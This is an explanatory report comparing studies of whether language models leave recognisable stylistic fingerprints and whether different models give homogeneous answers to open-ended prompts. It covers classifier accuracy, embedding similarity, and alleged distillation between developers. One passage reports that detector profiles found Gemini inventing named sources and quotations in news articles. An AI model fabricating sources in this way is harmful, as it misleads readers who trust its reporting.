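# Language model fingerprints and homogeneity between models

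## Models, model families and how their outputs are compared

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rival companies build them in similar ways. The companies train the same kind of neural network, the transformer, to predict the next piece of a text, and they use much of the same training material, such as Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. Two well-known attempts to measure whether the resulting models write alike seem to give opposite results.

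Chat models are easy to tell apart by their writing, though they seem to give similar answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models the same open-ended prompts and scored how similar the answers were. The average score for two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

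Both findings can be true, because a consistent habit of wording is enough to identify a writer even when the writer's ideas are ordinary, and because the two studies used methods that detect different things. Understanding how the methods differ requires some background on where the texts come from and how each method analyzes them.

### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A procedure called decoding then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so under controlled conditions the same prompt always gives the same answer. Chatbots more often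 use sampling, which draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and an unlikely token drawn early can change the rest of the answer.

Temperature and top-p control how a model draws each token. Temperature divides every token's score before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

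*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 increases the top token's probability to 0.869, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 0.453. With a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1, the model samples from only the first three tokens, because the first two have a total probability of 0.839 and the third brings it to 0.981.

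A model with its settings is effectively a probability distribution over possible answers, and each answer is one draw from it, so studies of similarity collect many answers. Jiang and colleagues took 50 from each model for each prompt, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, which allows considerable variety.

Decoding settings are hard to identify from the text. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one small Llama model with four decoding methods and trained a program to tell the methods apart two at a time. Its best accuracy was 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With five different temperatures, accuracy was 37.9%, where guessing would give 20%. These results cover only one model, but they make decoding settings an unlikely explanation for how easily the five chat models can be told apart.

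### Base models, families and versions

Developers build a model in two broad stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Preference optimisation typically follows, and trains the model to give the kinds of answer that raters prefer. Developers may add other reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things such as correct solutions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of base models, points out that the recipe varies between model families.

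Developers can also train several models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes, compared three lines trained from the base model OLMo 3 7B: a "Think" line for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" line for conversation, and an "RL-Zero" line trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. OLMo's developers also release checkpoints from the stages in between, so outsiders can see at which stage a habit appears, which they can't do when only the finished model is available.

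Models from different companies can also be related. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three other developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic's account of its competitors is right, some models from different developers have a partly shared ancestry, and a resemblance between them need not mean that they reached the same answers independently.

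A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name, a training history or both. Claude is a family, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 among its current models. A version is a fixed snapshot of a model. In Anthropic's older naming scheme, the identifier claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 gives the family, the model, its number and the snapshot date, 29 September 2025.

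These distinctions determine which models a result applies to. In the five-way test of Sun and colleagues, "ChatGPT" is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and "Claude" is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both companies have long since moved on to newer models. Old versions also become unavailable. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected answers from fifteen models. When they later went back to the same fifteen to check the effect of a small change in wording, the providers had retired two of them.

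### Classifiers and the chance level

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, in this case texts by source. To build one, researchers give every candidate model the same prompts, label each answer with the model that produced it, and set some of the answers aside for testing. The classifier predicts the source of each remaining text, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely next time. After several passes through these texts, the researchers test the classifier on the answers they set aside, which it can't have memorised because they weren't used in training.

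Sun and colleagues used 11,000 texts per model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They took an already trained neural network that represents texts as numbers, added a final layer with one output for each candidate, and trained the combined network on the first 512 tokens of each text.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With two equally common candidates it is 50%, and with five it is 20%. On 5,000 test texts from five models, random guessing would get about 4,000 wrong, while a classifier with 97.1% accuracy would get about 145 wrong.

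If all five models drew their answers from the same distribution, no classifier could reliably beat chance at identifying which model wrote a text. Accuracy above chance therefore shows that the distributions differ, but not where they differ or whether the difference would matter to a reader. The classifier could be relying on the ideas in an answer or on a stock opening such as "Certainly!". If a classifier fails to beat chance, that doesn't prove two models are identical, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

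Attribution means naming the model or developer behind a text. In closed-set attribution, the answer must come from a fixed list, so a text from a model outside the list is still assigned a name on it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any of Grok's texts and then tested it on them. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A similarity score is computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model produces the embeddings and is trained to place texts with related meanings close together. Jiang and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model, which by default turns any text, short or long, into 1,536 numbers, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*.

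Such a list describes an arrow in a space with 1,536 dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of these arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of that arrow's squared entries.

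The lists a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2) can be treated as arrows, each with length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Their dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8. Their cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, which is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. Length makes no difference, so (2, 4, 4) scores exactly 1 against (1, 2, 2). OpenAI scales all its embeddings to length 1, so their cosine similarity is equal to their dot product.

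A cosine similarity of 0.8 means that the embedding vectors of two texts are about 37 degrees apart, not that the texts are 80% the same. How alike two texts must be to reach that score depends on the embedding model.

The same two lists also show how the opening puzzle can arise. Suppose every answer from one model had an embedding very close to (1, 2, 2), and every answer from another had one very close to (2, 1, 2). The average similarity between the models would be about 0.89, above the top of the range that Jiang and colleagues report. Yet checking whether the first number is larger than the second would identify the source every time. Cosine similarity combines agreement across all the entries, whereas a classifier can use only the entries that reliably differ between the sources. Real embeddings are far messier, and the classifier in the five-way test had its own representation of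 the text, but the same reasoning applies.

### Repetition, homogeneity, content and form

Jiang and colleagues distinguish intra-model repetition, where one model gives similar answers when asked the same thing many times, from inter-model homogeneity, where different models give similar answers to the same prompt. Fifty answers from each of two models give 1,225 pairs within each model for measuring repetition, and 2,500 pairs across the two models for measuring homogeneity.

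Repetition within a model and similarity between models can occur independently. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each is completely repetitive, but they have no metaphors in common. If both instead choose evenly among the same hundred metaphors, neither repeats itself much, but asking the second model adds nothing that asking the first one again wouldn't. A classifier given only the metaphor would tell the two models apart with 100% accuracy in the first case and 50% in the second.

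*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models and reported distances, defined as 1 minus the similarity. Two answers to the same prompt were 0.101 apart on average when they came from the same model and 0.176 apart when they came from different models. Pairs drawn at random from all prompts and models were 0.895 apart. By this measure, changing the model adds some variety, but far less than changing the prompt.

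The other distinction is between content, which is what a response says, and form, which is how it is worded, organised and formatted. Two answers can recommend the same three cheeses, one in a chatty paragraph and the other in a bulleted list with bold headings. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of responses, with three raters per pair, first for overall similarity and then separately for similarity in meaning and in form. Meaning correlated more strongly with the overall rating (0.714, controlling for form), but form also correlated with it (0.326, controlling for meaning).

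One of their examples shows how far a single score can stray from a reader's impression. An embedding model gave two responses a similarity of 0.852, and the raters put the same pair at 3 out of 5 for meaning, 1 out of 5 for form and 2 out of 5 overall. (The embedding model was Qwen's, not OpenAI's, so the 0.852 isn't directly comparable with the scores in *Artificial Hivemind*.)

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from measurements like these. The first is that each model family's ordinary output carries a fingerprint, a pattern that helps identify the model without a watermark added by the developer. The second is that models from different developers have converged, so that they give nearly the same answers even when a prompt leaves room for many. The third, which Schaeffer and colleagues argue for, is that nobody has yet measured convergence properly, because a similarity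 score needs a baseline, the similarity expected between answers to the same prompt if models had not converged.

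## The view that each model family writes recognisably

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already trying to identify which language model had written a text. Sun and colleagues trace the task to work by Uchendu and colleagues in 2020, and McGovern and colleagues published a workshop paper, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, in 2024. Most research in those years was on telling AI writing from human writing, and few people had checked whether the major chatbots could be told apart.

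Sun and colleagues tested this view in February 2025 with a method borrowed from computer vision. In 2011 Torralba and Efros ran an experiment called "Name That Dataset" to expose the bias in collections of images. Liu and He later found that a neural network could still tell which of several large modern collections an image came from, even though those collections were meant to be diverse. The same reasoning applies to language models, because if they all wrote alike, a classifier could only guess which one had written a given text.

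### Accuracy on the models of 2024

The 97.1% result covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which were leading chat models in late 2024. Sun and colleagues gave each one the same prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of mostly synthetic dialogues, and left the sampling settings at their defaults.

They then repeated the test on four small assistants with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 9B from Google, Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba and Mistral 7B from Mistral AI. The classifier identified the correct model 96.3% of the time. Accuracy was 87.3% for the base versions of the same models. Guessing would give 25% in both cases.

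The classifiers were more accurate when they had only two models to choose between. Among the five chat models, the hardest pair to tell apart was ChatGPT and DeepSeek, at 97.2%, and the easiest was Gemini and DeepSeek, at 99.9%. The lowest accuracy for any pair was 81.7%, for the base versions of Llama and Qwen. The assistant versions of those two models were much easier to tell apart, at 97.8%. This suggests that post-training strengthens a fingerprint, but the difference in tasks may also explain some of the gap, because the base models were continuing passages from the web while the assistants were answering users.

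Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier learns only how each model handles one kind of prompt. They collected answers from the four small assistants to four sets of prompts. Besides UltraChat, they used Cosmopedia, designed for generating synthetic training data, and LmsysChat and WildChat, which contain real conversations with users. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it on all four. The lowest accuracy was 88.3%, for the classifier trained on Cosmopedia and tested on LmsysChat. But LmsysChat was hard for every classifier, including the one trained on it, which scored 91.8%. On any given set, classifiers trained on other prompts scored at most 3.7 percentage points lower than the one trained on that set, so most of what the classifiers learned about each model applied across the sets of prompts.

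The result doesn't depend on an especially powerful classifier either. Sun and colleagues' best network was LLM2vec, from 2024, but ELMo, from 2018, still reached 90.8% on the five chat models. Base models have fainter fingerprints, and the choice of classifier mattered far more for them. BERT, also from 2018, reached 66.0%, compared with 87.3% for LLM2vec.

Sun and colleagues also compared the wording of answers without a classifier. They used ROUGE-1, which scores how many words two texts have in common, up to a maximum of 1. Two answers to the same prompt averaged 0.660 when they came from the same chat model and 0.499 when they came from different ones. So a model's answers resemble each other more than they resemble another model's, which is necessary for any fingerprint.

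### What gives a model away

Chat models differ in obvious ways, such as how long their answers are and how many bullet points they use. Sun and colleagues tried to remove these differences by instruction. Accuracy in telling the four small assistants apart fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when they asked the models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text with no lists, bold or other formatting. The models generally complied, so length and layout can't be the main source of the fingerprint.

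The classifier was right about half the time when given only the first token of each answer, both for the chat models and for the small assistants. Its accuracy kept rising with more text and levelled off only after about 256 tokens, so a user who deleted the greeting would still leave plenty of other clues.

In their most informative experiments, Sun and colleagues removed part of the information from every answer, trained a classifier on what was left, and measured how far accuracy fell.

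| What the classifier saw | Five chat models | Four small assistants | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, without the words | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
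| (Random guessing) | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Shuffling the words in an answer destroys its grammar and argument, leaving only which words it used and how often. That was enough to identify the chat models with 88.9% accuracy. Word order helps somewhat, but word choice accounts for most of the accuracy.

Shuffling the letters also breaks up the words, leaving little more than a count of each letter. Accuracy on the chat models fell to 39.1%, because all five use letters in almost the same proportions. This is still nearly twice chance, so the proportions aren't quite identical. The drop is reassuring about the method because it shows that the classifier doesn't score highly on every input.

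Tests on shuffled words don't separate content from form, though, because a model that recommends different cheeses also uses different words. Words with almost no content are better evidence of a difference in style, since they turn up whatever the topic is. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models did.

A far simpler classifier did nearly as well. Sun and colleagues split each answer into single words and two-word phrases, and gave each a TF-IDF weight, which is high when a phrase is frequent in one answer but rare across the others. They passed the weights to a logistic regression, which learns a positive or negative score for each phrase and model, then adds up the scores. It was right 85.5% of the time on the chat models and 83.7% on the small assistants. A logistic regression is also easy to inspect, because the phrases with the largest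 scores are the ones that best identify a model.

The phrases that distinguished ChatGPT included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", while those for Claude included "here", "according to" and "based on". ChatGPT often began with "Certainly!" or "Below is", and Claude tended to refer back to the prompt, with openings like "According to the text". Among the small assistants, Llama introduced examples with "including" and "such as", and Gemma often addressed the user, with "let me" and "know if" among its most telling phrases. Most of these are connecting phrases that make little difference to what an answer recommends, so two models could give the same advice and still be easy to tell apart.

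Formatting helps identify a model even without any words. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text with the marker "xxx" and kept only the bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks. Accuracy was 73.1% on the chat models. ChatGPT put key points in bold within its numbered lists and added headers, whereas Claude made plain lists and often used neither bold nor headers. Formatting largely duplicates clues in the wording, since removing all punctuation and formatting from the full text lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The base models mostly wrote plain text, so formatting alone did little to distinguish them.

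In the formatting data, Gemini used far more italics than the other chat models, and Gemma, which Google also makes, stood out in a similar way among the small assistants. This is only one habit, but it suggests that some traits come from the developer rather than the individual model.

Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased the answers, which suggests that the models differ in what they choose to say as well as in wording and layout. To describe these differences, Sun and colleagues gave 35 pairs of unlabelled answers to ChatGPT, each with one answer by ChatGPT and one by Claude. ChatGPT described its own answers as detailed and full of context, and Claude's as concise and focused on the essentials. Claude, Grok and Gemini gave much the same description as judges, so it wasn't simply a result of ChatGPT's bias towards its own answers.

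### Later models in a narrower task

These results all come from models now about two years old, answering general requests. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) used later models and gave them much less freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed the same political statements under the same system prompt, which withheld the models' identities. The guess in an earlier paper from the same research programme was that short texts with such a fixed role would carry only a weak signal.

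Dietrich trained T5-base, a tiny network by current standards with 220 million parameters, to identify which model had written an analysis of a statement. It was trained on analyses of 55 statements and tested on analyses of 24 new ones, where it achieved an F1 score of 0.978 out of 1. F1 combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. Because the test statements were new, the network can't have relied on memorised details of what each model had written about a particular topic. Some of the clues were crude, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

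Dietrich also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do the same job without any training, by choosing from the four names. It was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It correctly identified 96.9% of Gemini's texts but only 43.6% of Mistral's. When Dietrich put 40 labelled examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

The texts were no more distinctive in the second test than in the first, but Claude's knowledge of the candidates had changed. A failure to name the author is therefore weak evidence that the author has no fingerprint.

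### The trouble with a fixed list

The main objection to these accuracy figures is that the classifier only had to choose from a short list of models. Such closed-set results hold only for the models on the list. Accuracy falls when the list includes closely related models, as it did to 59.8% when Sun and colleagues used four sizes of Qwen2.5. If the model that produced the text isn't on the list, the classifier still picks one that is.

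A test by Sun and colleagues shows the second problem clearly. They added Phi-4, a model with downloadable weights that was trained on a lot of synthetic text, to their five chat models. They then left out each of the six in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and recorded which models it attributed the missing model's answers to. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and it also attributed Claude's and Gemini's answers mainly to ChatGPT. It attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's own answers and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4.

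Sun and colleagues treat the most frequent wrong name as the missing model's closest match. This is a reasonable way to rank the candidates, but it doesn't measure how close the match is, because a model that resembled none of them would still be matched to one. In fact, a classifier trained on both Grok and ChatGPT told them apart 97.7% of the time.

This seriously limits the use of such a classifier for identifying which model wrote a text. An investigator who didn't know about Grok would have attributed four out of five of its texts to ChatGPT. Dietrich tried to address this by adding a fifth class, "unknown", made up of texts by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. But the network was also trained on texts from that class, so it may only have learned to recognise Qwen and Llama under another label. The test doesn't show how it would classify texts from a model absent from its training data.

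The objection is much weaker against the claim that the listed models write differently, because accuracy far above chance shows this however short the list is.

### Naming the developer without a list

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested open-ended attribution, in which the model can give any name rather than choose from a list. The researchers gave a current language model a single text and asked which developer, model family and version had written it. The model had no web access, tools, samples for comparison or special training.

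The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 25 briefs of each kind, for a total of 2,542 texts. Five models served as detectors.

| Detector | Right developer, all texts | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% |
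| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The first three rows of the middle column are the best current evidence that a model family writes recognisably. The detectors had no labelled examples, and the 13 models from the three big developers include several generations. Opus 5.5 recognised the developers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out after it, so it must have relied on habits that carry over from one release to the next.

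Several further results strengthen the finding. Opus 5.5 was just as good on opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Bulgarian and Japanese, where it named the right developer for 98.2% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its accuracy was also about the same for texts under 1,000 words as for longer ones. The detectors were not just recognising texts by their own developers' models, since Fable 5.2 was slightly worse on texts by Claude models (99.3%) than on those by OpenAI's and Google's (100%), and Gemini 4 Argon was least accurate on Google's.

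The fingerprint identified a model's family much more reliably than its version. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 10.7% of texts. It did so for 64% of the texts by three models released before the middle of 2025, but for one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead. That makes sense if a language model learns about other models from text on the web, where new releases have had little time to appear.

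Each detector also had to justify its answer with quotations, and Desai and colleagues pooled these explanations into a profile of each developer. The profiles from Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agree. GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence instead of inventing details to fill them, and often uses aphorisms. Claude treats opposing views charitably, uses dry humour, and ends quietly. Gemini piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and invents named sources and quotations in its news articles. In punctuation, GPT uses curly quotation marks and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes.

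Some of these are habits of form, but inventing a source affects the content. A model's explanation of its answer also doesn't prove what produced that answer, so the profiles are best read as descriptions of the texts, not as accounts of how the detectors work.

The figures of 98% and above have one large qualification. It is easier to recognise every text by a famous developer if you name that developer often, and the detectors did. Fable 5.2 attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, whose models had written only 297 of them. When it answered "Anthropic" it was right 50.6% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI", 38.7%. When it named one of the eight less famous developers it was right 79.0% of the time. So a text by Claude almost always gets the label "Claude", but in this collection only about half of the texts with that label deserve it. (The share would probably be higher among texts in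 everyday circulation, where Claude and ChatGPT are more common than they are in a collection with 21 of its 34 models from other developers.)

The two weakest detectors, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93% and 99% of all texts, respectively. DeepSeek's model never named Google and didn't recognise a single text by its own developer. Removing the list of candidates therefore doesn't entirely remove the problem with lists, because the detector in effect has its own list of the developers whose writing is most familiar to it.

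But a habit of naming famous companies too often can't explain how well the best detectors told the three big developers apart. Fable 5.2 made two mistakes in 973 texts. If Claude, GPT and Gemini wrote alike, a detector with that habit would still have to guess among the three.

### Why Kimi K3 passes for Claude

The mistakes on the other eight developers follow a pattern. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 to their developer, the Chinese company Moonshot. For the next release, Kimi K3, it never named Moonshot and nearly always answered Claude. Its recognition of Alibaba's models fell just as abruptly. It recognised between 80% and 89% of the texts from each of three earlier Qwen releases, but only 1% of those by Qwen3.8 27B and none by the larger Qwen3.8 Max. It attributed most of the Qwen3.8 texts to GPT.

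The same thing happened with several other new models. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, usually passed for Claude. Grok 4.7 and the two newest models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, usually passed for GPT.

The detectors may have guessed a famous name when they didn't recognise the author. The release dates fit this, because Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 and Grok 4.7 all came out after Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Desai and colleagues also found direct signs of such guessing. For most of the texts that the detectors wrongly credited to Claude, their explanations mentioned few of the traits that set Claude apart.

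Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three stronger detectors found the same dry wit in these models' texts as in Claude's, and Gemini 4 Argon also found the same spaced dashes. The detectors found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Lack of knowledge about newer models isn't enough to explain the errors, since Fable 5.2 easily identified texts by Argon, which was released in October.

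Desai and colleagues tested the fallback explanation without relying on the detectors by using Burrows' Delta, an established stylometric measure of the distance between two writers. Their version counts the 150 most common words and adds 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, such as semicolons and words per sentence. It converts each feature to standard deviations from the average for that kind of text, so that rare and common words count equally. The distance between two models is the average gap between them across all 166 features. The formula uses only these features, so it can't fall back on Anthropic or OpenAI as a default answer.

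The measure uses only word counts and simple features of form. In a basic check, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own developer, in stories, news and opinion pieces alike. This independently supports the view that these three families have fingerprints.

It also largely matched the detectors' mistakes. For models outside the three big families, Desai and colleagues compared how much closer each model was to Claude than to GPT with how often the detectors attributed its texts to Claude. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. For example, MiniMax's M2.5 was nearest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the detectors mostly attributed its texts to Claude. Its successor, M3, was nearest to GPT-5.6 Sol in news and opinion pieces, and the detectors attributed its texts to GPT instead.

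When Desai and colleagues split one model's texts into two random halves, the distance between the halves was about 0.2, which is roughly the noise in the measure. The newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, except Qwen3.8 27B, were between 0.21 and 0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model. Earlier releases from the same developers were at least 0.27 from theirs. On these features, Kimi K3 is almost as close to a Claude model as two halves of one model's texts are to each other.

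A general drift in style could also explain the resemblance. Clark and colleagues found that recent models from several developers write in a dense way that saves tokens and makes the text harder to read. A new model could end up near Claude by following this trend, without having any connection to Claude. To test this, Desai and colleagues estimated how much of each stylometric feature they could predict from six measures of density, subtracted that part, and recomputed the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still nearest to a GPT model. The shifts towards Claude kept a median of 60% of their size and the shifts towards GPT kept all of theirs, so density explains part of the resemblance to Claude and essentially none of the resemblance to GPT.

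That leaves distillation as the most likely reason, at least for Kimi K3. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory in which US agencies report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also cite a report by Anthropic of a Moonshot campaign against Claude between May and July 2026, the month Kimi K3 came out. Anthropic also reports a 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared in August. As for the resemblance to GPT, the US agencies say in the same advisory that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5, and Elon Musk testified in court that xAI, which makes Grok, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

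The evidence is circumstantial, and one case doesn't fully fit it. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign against Claude involved more exchanges than any other developer's, and those exchanges went into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 recognised 89% of Qwen3.6 27B's texts as Alibaba's. If Anthropic is right, a model can learn a great deal from Claude without sounding like it, perhaps because the exchanges were about coding or reasoning rather than prose.

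The claim that each model family writes recognisably holds very well for Claude, GPT and Gemini, and less well for some of the newest models from other developers. It may still hold for those models, since a trained classifier might recognise them. Desai and colleagues didn't train one on labelled texts by Kimi K3 and Claude, and in Dietrich's experiment 40 labelled examples were enough to make a mediocre detector nearly perfect.

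## The view that different models give nearly the same answers

Someone who asks three chatbots for a slogan wants three different slogans, but according to the second view, the slogans will usually be nearly the same. *Artificial Hivemind*, an October 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this view. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of its four best papers of 2025.

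The argument depends on open-ended prompts. If two models answer that the square root of 64 is 8, they agree because they are both right. But a request for a metaphor or a business idea has many good answers, so correctness can't explain why two models would choose the same one. Jiang and colleagues found that, on such prompts, individual models repeat themselves and different models give similar answers. They are more worried about the similarity between models.

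### Open-ended requests from real chats

Earlier tests of variety mostly used artificial tasks, such as asking for a random number or a name. Jiang and colleagues wanted requests that people really make, so they used WildChat, one of the collections of real conversations that Sun and colleagues used. They kept only non-toxic English requests of 15 to 200 characters sent to GPT-4 models, which left 37,426.

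GPT-4o then checked whether each request was meaningful, whether it was only a greeting or a question about the chatbot, and whether it had one suitable answer or many. It also reworded unclear requests. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries, which make up the Infinity-Chat dataset, and 8,817 closed ones, such as how many atoms are in a sample of sulfur.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers sorted about 100 queries by hand into six broad categories, divided the categories into 17 types, and had GPT-4o label the remaining queries. A query could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

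| Broad category | Most common type | Share of queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative content | (one type only) | 58.0% | A joke about electric vehicles |
| Brainstorming | (one type only) | 15.2% | A new smartwatch feature for older people |
| Questions with no settled answer | Analysis and interpretation | 22.6% | How inequality shapes international relations |
| Alternative perspectives | Controversial questions | 2.5% | Whether free speech is a paradox |
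| Alternative styles | Writing in a genre | 38.5% | A play script in the style of *Dilbert* |
| Seeking information | Explaining a concept | 23.6% | The benefits of hardwood floors |

The tests of similarity used 100 of these queries. Three people judged each query, and for 89 of them, a majority considered the query open-ended. The judges disagreed about how open the queries were. In 35% of the judgements, they thought more than 20 different answers would be reasonable, and in 19%, fewer than three. Some of the queries leave little room for variety. One asks for a short summary about the Nissan R390, a racing car from the 1990s, and any accurate summary will contain much the same facts.

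If narrow prompts caused the similarity, it should fall sharply on more open ones. Jiang and colleagues checked this with 42 models. The average similarity was 0.837 on the less open prompts and 0.800 on those that at least one of three people thought had more than 20 possible answers. The drop is small, although one person out of three is a loose standard for calling a prompt very open.

### How similar the answers were

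In the main test, 25 models each answered 100 prompts 50 times, for a total of 125,000 answers. The models were the largest or strongest of their families at the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B. All are now well over a year old.

The first kind of evidence is repetition within a model. For each model and prompt, Jiang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. When they paired answers at random from the whole pool, so that most pairs came from different prompts, the similarity was always between 0.1 and 0.2.

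They also tried min-p sampling, a decoding method designed for variety. It discards tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one, so the temperature can be raised without producing nonsense. The method reduced the most extreme repetition, but most of the similarity remained. Even at a temperature of 2.0, 61.2% of the scores were above 0.8.

Larger models repeated themselves more. Among Alibaba's Qwen2 models, the 72-billion-parameter version's answers had an average similarity above 0.8 on 70% of the prompts, compared with 20% for the half-billion-parameter version. A weak model's answers can also vary because it makes mistakes, so this doesn't show that the small model is more creative.

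The second kind of evidence is the average similarity between different models, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. That version of GPT-4o also scored 0.81 with OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini, and 0.79 with OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo. Two answers from GPT-4o itself had an average similarity of 0.88, so asking DeepSeek for a second answer instead of asking GPT-4o again would have added only a little variety. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were also the hardest pair for Sun and colleagues' classifier to tell apart.

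GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less similar to one another than GPT-4o was to DeepSeek. GPT-4o scored 0.75 with Claude and 0.72 with Gemini, and Claude and Gemini scored 0.71 with each other, while each of the three scored between 0.88 and 0.89 with itself. The evidence for a single "hivemind" is weaker for the three best-known families than for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen.

A score of 0.8 may only mean that two answers cover the same subject in a similar way. Two answers about the Nissan R390 scored 0.803, though one described a touring car with a V6 engine and the other a Le Mans car with a V8. A score near 1 does mean the same answer. Two 30-word essays on global warming that scored 0.996 were identical except for a couple of words near the end.

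The exact wording of the prompt made little difference. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 30 of the prompts in four ways each and gave all the versions to 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request.

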